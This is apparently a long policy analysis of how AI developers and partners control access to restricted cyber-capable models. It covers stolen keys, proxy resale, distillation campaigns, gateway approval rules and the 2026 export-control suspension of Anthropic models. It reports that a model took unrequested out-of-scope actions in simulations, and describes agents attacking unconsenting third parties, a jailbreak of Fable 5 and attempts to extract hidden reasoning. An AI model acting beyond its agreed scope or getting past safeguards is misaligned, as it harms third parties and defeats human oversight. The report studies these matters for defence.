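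Most of these objections concern names and business secrets, which the developer doesn't need for everyday monitoring. It could accept random codes instead of names, promise in the contract not to use the codes for sales, and ask for a client's name only after a serious alarm. Identifiers also help the partner because, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, they reduce the chance that one user's misuse will interrupt service for the whole organisation.

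### Who runs the other safeguards

Identifiers help to show who sent a request, but stopping or limiting harm requires other safeguards, most of which the partner controls. The timings in the table are rough estimates because products and contracts vary.

| Safeguard | Who must run it | How quickly it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | The developer or cloud host | Within seconds for one request; hours or days for a pattern |
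| Defined test scope | The partner, with the client's agreement | At once if software enforces it; otherwise when somebody checks |
| Human approval | The partner | Minutes or hours, before the action |
| Audit | An outside auditor or the developer, using the partner's records | Weeks or months afterwards |
| Incident reporting | The partner | Hours or days after it discovers the problem |
| Revocation | The developer or host for the partner; the partner for its own customers | Within minutes of a decision, which may itself take days |

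A classifier is an automated filter that estimates how dangerous a request or reply is. Microsoft's filters check replies as the model produces them, and OpenAI may hold back a reply to a suspicious user while it runs further checks. Because they work this quickly, classifiers are the only safeguard in the table that a developer can apply to every request without the partner's help. But they cannot detect whether the target's owner has agreed to the test.

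The partner can settle that question by enforcing the scope in software. For the ferry company's test, the firm could set up a machine that can reach only the booking site. A mistyped address would then do no harm, and neither would a dishonest consultant who stayed on that machine. A scope written only in the contract does nothing until somebody compares it with the logs. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that OpenAI recommends isolated environments and defined authorisation scopes, with human oversight for higher-risk activity.

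Human approval works best when there is little to approve. A tester who has to approve 300 steps a day will start clicking without reading, but one who only has to confirm attempts to enter a live system will probably read each command first. The partner should save human approval for actions that could damage a system or reach a new one, and let software enforce the limits on everything else.

Audits are too slow to stop an attack, but they can show whether a partner applies the other safeguards it claims to have. The auditor should choose the cases. It could draw a random sample of jobs from the operator's logs and ask the partner for the client's name, proof of the owner's permission and the name of the person who approved the work. If 2 per cent of a partner's jobs lack permission, a sample of 50 has about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has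 about a 95 per cent chance. The developer has no logs for models on Bedrock, so it would need help from Amazon or the customer to draw the sample.

A developer can learn from incident reports about actions that never appeared in its own logs. But the partner has to discover the incident first, and it may hesitate to report something that could lead it to lose access. Whatever the law requires, the developer can set a short reporting deadline in the contract and treat partners that report promptly more leniently than those that conceal incidents.

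Revoking a partner's access is quick, but deciding whether to do it is hard. Cutting off a partner that protects 300 hospitals might stop one criminal but leave the hospitals without part of their defence. A seven-day warning period gives an honest business time to fix a problem in its app, but it is far too long if someone is using a restricted model to write exploits. It would be better to suspend the suspicious client or project at once, while a person at the developer decides whether to cut off the partner.

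### When the model leaves the agreed scope

A model can act out of scope even when a vetted user has an honest purpose. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra took out-of-scope action that nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of simulation runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The rate may well be lower in ordinary use, with the classifiers on. But cyber partners want models with fewer filters and refusals, so they can't rely on those filters to catch everything.

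Suppose the ferry company's booking site depends on a payment firm. An agent that finds no way into the site might try to get in through the payment firm, which never agreed to a test. The consultant asked for nothing improper, so a review of their instructions would not reveal the problem. To catch it, the partner has to watch what the agent does as well as what people ask it to do. The machine that can reach only the booking site would also help, because it blocks the connection whether a person or a model attempts it.

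Cloud companies now sell tools for this purpose. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that Amazon's AgentCore can give an agent its own identity, restrict what it can access and record its actions. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, argues that an agent should have no more permissions than the employee it works for. But a penetration tester already has broad permissions, so a partner should give the agent only those the current job needs.

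Van der Hout thinks control is harder outside Amazon's cloud because large companies run agents across several clouds and other suppliers' software. She also says customers need their own ways to test whether a cloud provider's controls work. A partner has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because the developer or host may hold the model's replies from a test, the partner the commands its machines ran, and the client the logs of the system under attack. An investigator can match these records within hours if the partner puts the same job number on its requests, commands and approvals, and gives the client the times and network addresses of the test.

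## How has access escaped approved channels, and how is resale policed?

Matching logs helps an investigator who already knows which partner to examine. In several cases in 2026, however, people used a model without authorisation. Some got in through a supplier's systems or with a stolen key. Many more used accounts opened under false pretences, often through businesses that resell access without permission. Most of the misuse that developers have disclosed involved generally available models, but the same weaknesses could expose a restricted one.

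### Mythos Preview and the contractor

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's work accounts and machines. Anthropic was offering the model only to approved organisations at the time. Bloomberg's description of the group relies on its own sources, so it is weaker evidence than a technical investigation with published logs.

Anthropic's later disclosures are mildly reassuring. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. But Anthropic could report only the misuse it had detected, and unauthorized use need not be malicious. It is therefore still unclear what the April group did with Mythos Preview.

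The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, not a distribution partner, so the case is not evidence that approved partners screen their customers badly. It is relevant to how partners manage their own staff, because a developer that lets another company's workers use a restricted model depends on that company to know who those workers are.

Suppose a security firm tells OpenAI that twelve testers will use a Red model. The firm then gives a temporary worker an account on the testers' server to install updates. If anyone logged in to that server can reach the model, thirteen people have access and OpenAI knows about only twelve. Requiring each person to log in to the model separately would prevent this. OpenAI could also compare the firm's list of approved testers with the names in its login records every month, which would take a few minutes for a team of that size.

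### A stolen key

A thief who uses a genuine customer's key benefits from the checks that customer has already passed. Anthropic's September report describes criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In several break-ins, they stole AI service keys from their targets' software suppliers. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

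Vetting the key's owner more closely would have made no difference, because the owner had done nothing wrong. Being able to cancel a key within minutes did not help the retail chain either, because the attacker had already had three weeks. Anthropic disrupted the activity and shared information with the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate.

A stolen key is much less useful if it works only from network addresses that the customer has registered, as OpenAI normally requires for GPT-6 Cyber. An unexpected bill can also reveal the theft. A dental practice would question a sudden $4,000 charge for AI, but a penetration-testing firm might attribute the same increase to a busy month. Such a firm would do better to create a new key for each job and cancel it when the job ends, which limits how long a stolen key works.

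### Proxy services and fake accounts

Unauthorised resale happens on a far larger scale. A proxy service opens accounts with a developer and sends its own customers' requests through them. The developer sees the proxy's account and location, while the customer may be in a country where the developer refuses to sell. Anthropic's ban on sales to China creates demand for these services there.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using such services to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Developers routinely distil their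 own models to make cheaper versions, so Anthropic is objecting to the lack of permission and the concealment. Fortune (2026) reported the accusations as Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic calls the networks behind these services "hydra clusters". They spread requests over many accounts, some on Anthropic's own platform and others on cloud hosts. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

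A developer that relies on cloud hosts for monitoring has a harder time when a network uses several platforms. Anthropic might see 5,000 of the network's accounts while Amazon and Google each see a few thousand others, and none of the three would know how large the network was. Anthropic attributed the campaigns partly by comparing IP addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other companies that had noticed the same people on their own platforms confirmed its findings.

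Controls were often weakest when an account was opened. Anthropic found that fraudsters most commonly exploited accounts for education, security research programmes and start-ups, and it has since strengthened its checks on all three. Developers tend to make access easy for these groups because many of them have little money or paperwork. Security researchers are also among the main users that programmes such as Daybreak are meant to reach. A developer that offers these groups cheap or simplified access has to expect that some applicants will be impostors.

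Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A network of existing accounts can therefore reach a generally available model almost as soon as honest customers do. A restricted model would be harder to reach this way, because each account would need separate approval.

### Larger numbers in September

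By September the reported volumes were much higher. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic found more than 151 million such interactions from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July. Anthropic said it had stopped campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including those of Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and attributed the largest to people linked to Alibaba.

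Unauthorised resale can harm users as well as the developer. Moonshot, which runs a rival chatbot, relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Süddeutsche Zeitung adds that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly fed live conversations into Claude, some containing sensitive information, and used the answers as training data. If so, someone who asked Moonshot's chatbot about a medical problem may have had the question sent to an American company without knowing it.

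The American government has made similar accusations. According to ASIS International, an April 2026 White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports a September warning from the three American security agencies. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the allegations lacked a factual and legal basis, and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique.

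Each side has an interest in having its version believed. Anthropic has the logs, but it competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that limit their supply of chips. Its count of fraudulent accounts is probably more reliable than its view of what the rival laboratories gained from them. Anthropic claims that these companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models, but outsiders would need to know what was in the companies' training data to test this.

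### The campaign OpenAI stopped in July

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the internal record a model makes as it works through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from the final answer, partly because it could help others reproduce the model's abilities. The operators tried to obtain the reasoning through requests to the models, and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its stored conversations.

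The effort to copy OpenAI's model capabilities began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests that fit an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related activity among a group of more than 15,000 users, which it fully disrupted by 28 July. The 16,000 requests were extraction attempts, and Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI gave no success rate.

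OpenAI linked a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to the same operation. The link does not establish that Moonshot trained a model on the results. In July, Moonshot had denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was then too soon to judge whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

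It is unclear whether resellers were involved. Some of the accounts' activity passed through third-party providers, and OpenAI worked with them to disrupt it. Tom's Hardware does not identify the providers. They could be unauthorised resellers, but they could equally be approved cloud hosts or gateways whose customers had deceived them, so the case is poor evidence that the providers were at fault.

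OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up checks, closed a weakness in how it protected the hidden reasoning and watched more closely for related networks. It also shared its findings with other developers and with governments. Its next step was to give partner-hosted versions of its models the same protections as its own tools, which implies that some of those versions still lacked them two months after the campaign. If a developer fixes a weakness on its own platform first, attackers may simply move to its partners, so it should agree with cloud hosts in advance how quickly they will install such fixes.

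### Why these campaigns are hard to spot

The four sets of figures count different things over different periods, and some may overlap, so adding them would be misleading. Dividing the requests by the accounts is more useful because it gives a rough idea of how active each account appeared to the developer.

| Activity | Accounts or users | Requests or exchanges | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
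| Claude: three laboratories, disclosed in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Claude: fraudulent accounts, May to July 2026 | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million | About 43,000 |
| Claude: requests relayed by Moonshot over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| OpenAI: extraction attempts on 24 and 25 July 2026 | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

A request limit might catch an account that sends 43,000 requests in three months, which is more than most individual users send, although a busy company could easily send that many. It would miss an account that sends 56 requests in ten days, which looks like ordinary use, and it would miss all of the OpenAI users. To find those, the developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending similar requests, or that many accounts share a payment card or network address. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods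 and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's case.

Networks of accounts are harder to detect when approved partners send no customer identifiers, because the developer has no separate accounts to compare. Each partner would have to look for these networks itself, and it sees only its own customers. A network with ten accounts at each of 500 partners might escape detection by all of them.

### Making fake accounts expensive

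Banning accounts achieves little if new ones are cheap. Suppose a proxy service pays $5 to open each account, including a phone number and a false name. At the February average of 670 exchanges per account, this adds less than one cent per exchange. Opening all 24,000 accounts would cost $120,000, a small sum for an AI laboratory.

Strict identity checks and fast detection work much better together than either does alone. If stricter checks raised the price of an account to $50, each exchange would still cost only about seven cents more. If the developer also learned to find each account after 50 exchanges, the added cost would be $1 per exchange, or $16 million for the whole campaign. The proxy service would have to pay for the check again every time it lost an account, but an honest student would go through it only once.

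This reasoning applies to distillation, which needs a large number of answers. It is weaker for cyber misuse, because a criminal might need only a few dozen exchanges to write a working exploit. Even at $1 each, those exchanges would cost little compared with a ransom payment. Developers of restricted cyber models therefore have to rely more on approving each user before granting access.

Distillation also threatens one of the main benefits of restricting a model. The developer can cancel an account, but it cannot take back abilities that another company has already trained into its own model. If that company successfully distills a restricted cyber model and releases the result as an open-weight model, it could shorten the four-to-seven-month delay that AISI estimated. OpenAI argues that the risk grows as models gain more dual-use abilities.

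There is little public evidence that access to a restricted model has escaped approved channels. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic sells Fable generally but restricts Mythos, so that case might be a leak from an approved channel or just another set of fake accounts.

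### OpenAI's approval rule for gateways

Three weeks after disclosing the July campaign, OpenAI changed its rules on intermediaries. Since 20 November, companies have needed OpenAI's "prior review and approval" to let others use its models directly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) applies this requirement to any "model-access intermediary platform" or similar service, but not to an application merely because it uses a model to run its own features.

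According to Infobae (2026), the July campaign sped up the change. The timing makes this plausible, as does the update's explicit ban on attempts to extract protected reasoning. But the update also covers child safety, high-stakes decisions and national security, so OpenAI may have been planning a general revision anyway.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) already barred customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts and from sharing their login details with outsiders. They also made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including their own users' activity. The new policy adds a formal route to approval and names the kind of business that must use it.

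The distinction depends on direct access, but some services are borderline. The table applies the wording to five examples, though OpenAI may interpret it differently in practice.

| Service | Is approval needed under the gateway rule? |
|---|---|
| A router through which programmers send requests to many companies' models | Yes |
| A consultancy that lets clients send any request through its account | Probably |
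| Accounting software that uses a model to draft invoices | No |
| A security firm that runs a model itself and gives clients a report | Probably not, though restricted models need separate approval under Daybreak |
| A product with a chat window that passes any question to the model | Unclear |

The chat window is the hardest case. Its maker can fairly call it a product feature, which does not by itself trigger the policy's rule. But if the window adds no limits, its customers can do nearly everything a gateway's customers can. A business could try to avoid review by offering open access through a simple application. OpenAI could prevent this by judging a service on what its customers can ask the model to do, whatever the product looks like.

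Some gateways may already have permission. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) states that existing agreements, and any express permissions in them, continue to apply. A cloud host whose contract lets it offer OpenAI's models should therefore not need new permission. A small router that opened an ordinary account and began selling access has no such permission, and it was probably in breach of the older terms too.

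### What an approved gateway has to do

The policy does not list the duties of approved gateways. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives a fuller account, which may reflect OpenAI's announcement of the change. According to the article, approved providers must have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address any concerns and keep enforcement consistent across their services. OpenAI aims to apply similar protection wherever people reach its models.

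These duties are sensible, but a gateway would need more detail to carry them out. If OpenAI reports that a customer is asking for stolen-password tools, the gateway has to know whether it has an hour or a week to respond, and whether to cut the customer off from OpenAI's models alone or from every model it carries. Consistent enforcement might mean that a customer banned for fraud in the gateway's API also loses access to its chat product. OpenAI may well settle these points in contracts with individual gateways.

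The duty to investigate could be the most valuable, because a gateway may know things that OpenAI doesn't, such as that one bank card pays for 40 seemingly unrelated accounts. This depends on the gateway keeping and comparing payment records, which a business that sells anonymous access for cryptocurrency is unlikely to want to do. The approval process gives OpenAI a good opportunity to refuse such a business.

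The rule mainly affects businesses that operate openly and want to stay on good terms with OpenAI. It will have less effect on the proxy networks that Anthropic described, because a service that already runs thousands of accounts under false names is unlikely to apply for review. OpenAI still has to find those accounts one by one. The rule may also help customers avoid illegitimate services, since they can now ask a gateway whether OpenAI has approved it. A public list of approved gateways would make the answer easier to check, but the policy does not provide for one.

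### Anthropic's resale terms

Like OpenAI, Anthropic requires businesses to get its approval before reselling direct access to its models. Its commercial terms in 2025 barred customers from reselling Claude without express permission and from using it to build competing models. Authorised resellers such as CloudKeeper and Westcon-Comstor have that permission.

Anthropic bans resale in general terms and leaves customers to work out whether a particular product amounts to resale. OpenAI has a separate rule for intermediaries, and its policy states that ordinary application makers do not fall under that rule just because they integrate a model into their product. This helps small software companies, which might otherwise worry that charging for a product with GPT inside it counts as reselling the model.

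Geography matters more in Anthropic's published approach than in OpenAI's. To comply with Anthropic's regional and ownership bans, an authorised reseller has to ask where a customer is and who owns it. OpenAI's gateway clause does not mention location or ownership, though its other terms or its contracts with gateways may.

### Do the rules protect users or OpenAI's market?

OpenAI's new rules can also be read as a way to protect its business. A programmer who uses a gateway may be able to switch to a rival's model by changing one line of code. Customers expect a gateway to carry the leading models, so one that loses access to GPT may also lose many customers. The power to approve gateways therefore gives OpenAI influence over companies that also sell its competitors' products.

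The wording of the gateway clause gives this reading limited support. Gateways can still carry rival models, recommend them and set their own prices. The exemption for applications also makes sense on safety grounds, because an application such as invoice software restricts what its users can ask for, while a gateway usually accepts any request. If OpenAI only wanted to keep customers, it would have good reason to review applications too, since many of them can switch models.

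However, the clause sets no standard for approval and no deadline for a decision. It applies equally to gateways that offer only OpenAI's weakest models. OpenAI could reject a successful gateway for commercial reasons and cite safety, and the gateway would struggle to disprove this. The policy lets users appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced it wrongly, but does not specify whether this covers a refused application.

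The commercial motive is easier to see in the rule on training. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models or their outputs to train systems "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The policy justifies this on safety grounds, because training on outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is a real danger, but the rule's scope does not match it. The rule would cover a harmless homework helper that competes with ChatGPT, but might not cover a specialised model for writing exploits if nobody could use it as a substitute for an OpenAI product. OpenAI's separate ban on malicious cyber activity could still apply to the exploit model.

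OpenAI's rule is based on whether the new model competes, whereas a rule concerned only with safety would be based on what the model can do and how well its maker has protected it. OpenAI's interest in limiting competition predates the campaigns it disclosed in 2026, since its 2023 business terms already restricted the use of outputs to develop competing models. This interest does not make the safety argument false, because one rule can serve both purposes.

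OpenAI's decisions on gateways will be better evidence of its motives than the wording. The safety explanation will look convincing if OpenAI approves gateways that carry dozens of rival models and refuses those that cannot identify their customers. It will look unconvincing if two gateways have equally good safeguards and OpenAI refuses the one that takes more of its business. Outsiders could make that comparison if OpenAI published how many applications it refuses each year and why, without naming the applicants.

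## What can governments require of developers and their partners?

OpenAI and Anthropic set their own rules on who may use and resell their models, but a government can override those rules at short notice. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under export controls, the laws that limit which goods and technology may leave the country or reach foreigners. Anthropic and its partners couldn't shut off only the people the order covered, so they shut off every user within hours. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks.

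### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, had more safeguards than the restricted Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon hosts Claude, so the warning came from one of Anthropic's own partners.

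Anthropic received the order at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

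The two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak justified this. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the order.

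The administration put more weight on how Anthropic had behaved. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Another reason may have been a reported fear among officials that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). That report has only one source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

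### Shutting off the partners

The cut-off reached partners the same evening. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) gives the time as 9.26 pm on 12 June in Washington (1.26 am UTC on 13 June), about four hours after Anthropic received the order. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot programming assistant on 12 June. The gateway company Vercel also stopped offering the model that day, and its *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* warned customers that the company did not know if or when access would return.

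Some customers found out about the order when their software stopped working. GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code, had built Fable 5 into its chat assistant. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that on 13 June everyone who chose the model got an error, and that GitLab then removed it from the service. Users could pick another model by hand, so the harm was small. The same failure would be more serious in a security product that sorts alerts unattended overnight. Partners that depend on one restricted model need to choose and test a substitute in advance, because an order like this gives them no time to prepare.

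They also need to tell their customers when a model's availability changes. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June but not its suspension or return. Google may have told customers in another way, but anyone relying on the release notes would have thought the model was still available.

### The return in stages

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Bove puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Officials could review these organisations one by one, which was impossible for the general public. That may be why they cleared Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer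 safeguards.

*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Vercel restored it the same day, as announced in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic had promised to restore access on Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

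Amazon's service was at least partly working by the early hours of 1 July, Washington time. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a test by a Japanese company that resells Claude. The company's requests succeeded through Amazon's American route but failed through the global one, and it could not identify the cause. Amazon's cloud customers may therefore have regained access at different times.

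Some websites claimed that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June, with checks on users' nationality. One of them, Tech Jacks Solutions, later withdrew the claim and reported that both models were still offline on 22 June. Wingrove and Metz also described Fable 5 as restricted on 27 June. The false claim also misleadingly implied that Anthropic had found a workable way to check nationality.

### What Anthropic agreed to

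Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. By its own account, the classifier does so in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The price is that it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic made four broader commitments to the government as well:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before release.
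- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

The order restricted who could use the models, but the commitments in the published settlement cover what the models refuse and what Anthropic tells the government. None of them concerns users' nationality or how partners check their customers. This suggests the nationality rule was mainly a quick way to get the models withdrawn. However, Anthropic may have made other promises in private, and Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what had satisfied officials about Mythos 5.

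Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Severity would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. In June, the scale would have given both sides the same criteria to argue about. For example, Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same work would have lowered the score on the first criterion. The scores would be more persuasive if someone other than the model's developer assigned them.

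### Exports that never leave the country

Export-control law covers several ways technology can reach foreigners. The table shows how the law's main terms apply to a controlled chip design and how they would apply to a hosted model, assuming that using the model counts as receiving it.

| Term | Meaning | With a chip design | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending a controlled item out of the United States | An American firm emails the design to Germany | A user in Germany sends requests to a model in Virginia |
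| Re-export | Sending the item from one foreign country to another | The German firm forwards the design to Brazil | A German reseller gives a Brazilian customer access |
| In-country transfer | Passing the item to a new user, or putting it to a new use, within one foreign country | The German firm gives the design to another German firm | A German consultancy lets a German client use its account |
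| Deemed export | Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States | A French engineer reads the design in Boston | A French engineer uses the model in Boston |

A deemed export occurs without anything crossing a border. The law treats showing a controlled design to a foreign engineer as an export to the engineer's home country, because the engineer could take the knowledge there. A deemed re-export is the same kind of release made abroad, such as when a German firm shows the design to a Brazilian employee.

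Anthropic described the June order as covering any foreign national, while lawyers at Mayer Brown described it as covering foreign persons, a term that under the usual rules excludes permanent residents of the United States. An Indian citizen with permanent residence might be barred under the first description but not the second. To apply the rule, a company would need to know people's immigration status as well as their citizenship.

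The last column of the table is legally disputed. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a Mayer Brown article on Mondaq, cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. By that reasoning, no export occurs when a user in Germany asks Claude a question, because the user receives only an answer. The June order, however, treated access itself as needing a licence.

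The government's broader reading makes some sense. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be a serious loss, but an attacker could use the model to write an exploit without them. Reddie describes what crosses the border as access to a capability. A law that protected only the weights would let a foreign intelligence service pay for that access.

Even so, the order was much broader than that danger. Commerce relied partly on its power to stop items from reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that this concern had a factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using the power to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The order covered even people who were unlikely to pass anything to Russian military intelligence, such as a Canadian nurse who used Fable 5 to summarise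 medical papers.

The department used an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter can take effect immediately, which is useful in an emergency, but other companies get no chance to comment and may not learn what standard applies to them. Hoefer warns that a series of individual decisions can come to act as a general rule without public debate.

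Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Now that Commerce has lifted the controls, the court may have little left to decide, which would leave unsettled whether the government can issue such an order again.

### Checking nationality through a chain

A nationality rule is hard to apply even to a developer's direct customers. A login can reveal someone's location and payment card, but these don't establish citizenship, since an American can log in from Berlin. Anthropic's regional and ownership bans apply to companies, so enforcing them does not require knowing the citizenship of a company's staff.

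Each partner in the chain makes it harder to obey the order selectively. For example, a software vendor in Texas might build Fable 5 into a program for writing insurance reports and sell it to 400 insurers with 50 users each. Anthropic would see one account, but it would need the nationality of 20,000 people who have no contract with it and may not know they are using Claude. The vendor wouldn't have this information either, because its customers are the insurers. The insurers' personnel departments may have it for employees, but probably not for every contractor. A customer identifier would not help, because it does not reveal nationality.

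Some requests come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for automated agents and internal tools that send data to a controlled model. An agent might check a company's code every night, including files by programmers in five countries. It is unclear whether the relevant person is the one who set up the agent, wrote the code or reads the results. The law firm also warns about software that automatically adopts the latest model, which could start using a controlled one without anybody choosing to.

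A developer could try to bar foreign nationals from the model through a flow-down term, but changing thousands of contracts would take weeks or months, and the June order took effect immediately. A firm that hired only American citizens to keep its access might also break federal discrimination law.

In its letter of 26 June, the government switched from approving people to approving organisations, a more practical approach that developers already used. The letter listed approved organisations in an annex and exempted them and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A French engineer at a listed electricity company, for example, could use the model without a nationality check.

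The exemption still leaves difficult cases in a partner network. Read literally, it covers a listed company's foreign employees but not its foreign contractors, who often do specialist security work. It is also unclear whether a listed security firm could use Mythos 5 on behalf of an unlisted client in Canada. The firm would have a stronger case if the client received only the model's output, but if the firm's report included a working exploit, it would be wise to ask a lawyer whether sending the report to Canada required a separate licence.

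### Should the government choose the recipients?

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on the same day that Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations. At the administration's request, it first gave a small group of partners a preview and planned wider access in the following weeks. Wingrove and Metz say the US government approved these partners, but OpenAI's own statement, quoted by Mondaq, refers only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". If officials must approve each partner, a customer could go without access simply because nobody has answered, whereas if OpenAI only sends officials a list, customers get access unless somebody objects.

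The administration sent OpenAI a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received, but two weeks after the Fable shutdown, a request was hard to refuse. Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could threaten Anthropic's planned public offering, and OpenAI was preparing one too. A request is also harder to challenge in court. Legion LegalTech could sue over a Commerce Department order, but a company left off OpenAI's list would have struggled to identify a government decision to contest.

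There are good reasons to involve the government in choosing who gets the most dangerous models. Its intelligence agencies may know that an apparently ordinary software firm works for a foreign spy service, which a developer could not discover from share registers and references. Officials can also prioritize a water utility that would never be a valuable customer. Reddie points out that companies' strong commercial incentives may not match public aims, and that companies must compete with one another while protecting national security. A common government list would also stop an applicant rejected by one developer from trying the next.

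Political favouritism is a serious danger, however. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. This doesn't show that the dispute influenced the June order, and the Commerce Department may have acted only on Amazon's report. But when officials publish neither their criteria nor their reasons, a company that has criticised the administration cannot tell whether its loss of access was justified.

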